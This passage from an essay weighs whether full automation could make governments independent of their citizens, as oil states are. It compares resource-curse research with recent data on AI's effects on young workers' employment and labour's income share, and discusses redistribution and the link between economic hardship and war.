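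Even if the curse is real, it may not apply to countries that are already democracies. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that greater dependence on resource revenue made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, Canada and Britain had institutions that could hold governments to account before they found large amounts of oil. Binder's phrase "every state" therefore goes beyond the evidence.

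But the result is only partly reassuring. Wiens and colleagues classify each country as either a democracy or an autocracy, so their method would miss a democracy in which elections continued but mattered less, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues predict. Full automation could also have stronger effects than oil, because no oil state has ever been able to do without nearly all its people. Norway, for example, still needs teachers, police officers and taxpayers.

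The comparison with oil states is also weak evidence that people would become destitute. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Ross has little doubt that oil has made Saudi Arabia far richer than it would otherwise be, and its rulers stay in power partly by sharing some of the money. Oil states are better evidence that people could lose political control.

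Governments may also find it harder to raise revenue from AI profits than from oil. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreign companies supply the AI and book their profits abroad. A tax on robots is easy to collect but misses most of the lasting profit, which comes from intellectual property. A levy on digital services reaches that profit wherever the servers are. A country that managed to collect neither could lose its revenue from wage taxes and have little to replace it.

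### Employment and income so far

AI has not yet put large numbers of people out of work, but the clearest signs of change are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They compared jobs whose tasks AI can often do, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed jobs. After allowing for changes that affected whole firms, they found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed jobs.

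Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, uses a simpler comparison, which shows the gap growing from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed jobs, so if that had grown by 10 percent, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment in the exposed jobs had fallen by about 11 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and companies seem to be cutting back on hiring young people more than dismissing them.

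The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for rising interest rates, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before AI was widely used.

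*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026. It found no significant rise among recent graduates, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result. Both studies could be right, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job and so not be counted as unemployed.

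France shows a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other companies.

American workers' share of income has fallen to a record low, but most of the fall came before modern AI. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the latest official figure. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the share for nonfarm businesses, which was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least nine of the roughly 13 points lost since 1960 had been lost by about 2010. EconoTimes' *US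 labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Barr, who dates the start of the decline to 2001.

A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). This year may be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks recent productivity gains predate AI. The predicted collapse of wages has not happened so far.

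### What could protect people's position

People may go on paying for human work even when machines could do it. Binder accepts that they may still want human babysitters and singers. If people spend a fifth of all income on services from other people, and wages are the only cost of those services, then wages can't fall below a fifth of income, however much the machines produce. But in a rapidly growing economy, owners might reinvest half of all income in more factories. If people then spent a fifth of the remainder on these services, that would be only a tenth of all income.

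New kinds of work have replaced old ones many times. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI might learn the new jobs as fast as employers create them. The American payroll records give some reason for hope, since employment has grown among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice. This growth may last only until robots and AI systems gain similar experience.

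Governments could also redistribute the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A state that owned the robots would resemble an oil state more closely than one that taxed private owners, and oil did most harm to democracy after governments took it over. Paying each citizen a fixed dividend would leave less to a ruler's discretion. Alaska has paid a dividend from oil money since 1982, but its governor cut the payment by about half in 2016, so even a dividend needs political protection.

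The findings of Wiens and colleagues suggest that voters have a good chance of controlling how leaders spend new revenue if they can already remove those leaders when the revenue arrives. *Position* likewise urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. This advice is more practical for democracies than for the many countries where people now have little control over the government.

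People might also interrupt the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps advancing while people gradually lose power. Millions of unemployed voters could demand that a government slow automation or tax it heavily. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to weaken such efforts, since a country that kept people in its factories and army might fall behind. Gubrud expected assemblers to cause upheaval within a few years, but slower growth in ordinary factories would probably give governments longer to pass laws and set up payments.

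### From hardship at home to war abroad

The last step in Gubrud's argument has the least support. *Nanotechnology and International Security* does not test it, and research on oil provides little evidence about it either. Ross finds that oil helps to start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries, especially where it lies in territory of marginalised ethnic groups, but these are mostly civil wars.

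Economic hardship has led to war in some cases but not in others. The Nazi party won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after unemployment had soared, and Hitler's government later started a world war. In the United States, about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, and the newly elected president, Franklin Roosevelt, expanded relief. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 during an economic crisis and large protests. Greece lost about a quarter of its output after 2008 but did not start a war. Statistical research on "diversionary" wars, which leaders start to distract people from trouble at home, has produced mixed results. Hardship may make war more likely in some countries, but how governments respond to it seems to matter at least as much.

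Automation could also lead to war without any public anger. A demagogue needs supporters who still have some power, so the danger Gubrud describes is greatest while people are losing their jobs but can still vote or riot. The rulers Binder describes no longer need supporters, soldiers or workers' taxes, and would face less resistance if they chose to fight. In Richardson's equations, this would lower a and b, the coefficients for the burden of arms. No government is yet as independent of its people as those rulers. Russia, which ignores public opinion more than most, still has to recruit soldiers and find workers for its drone factories.
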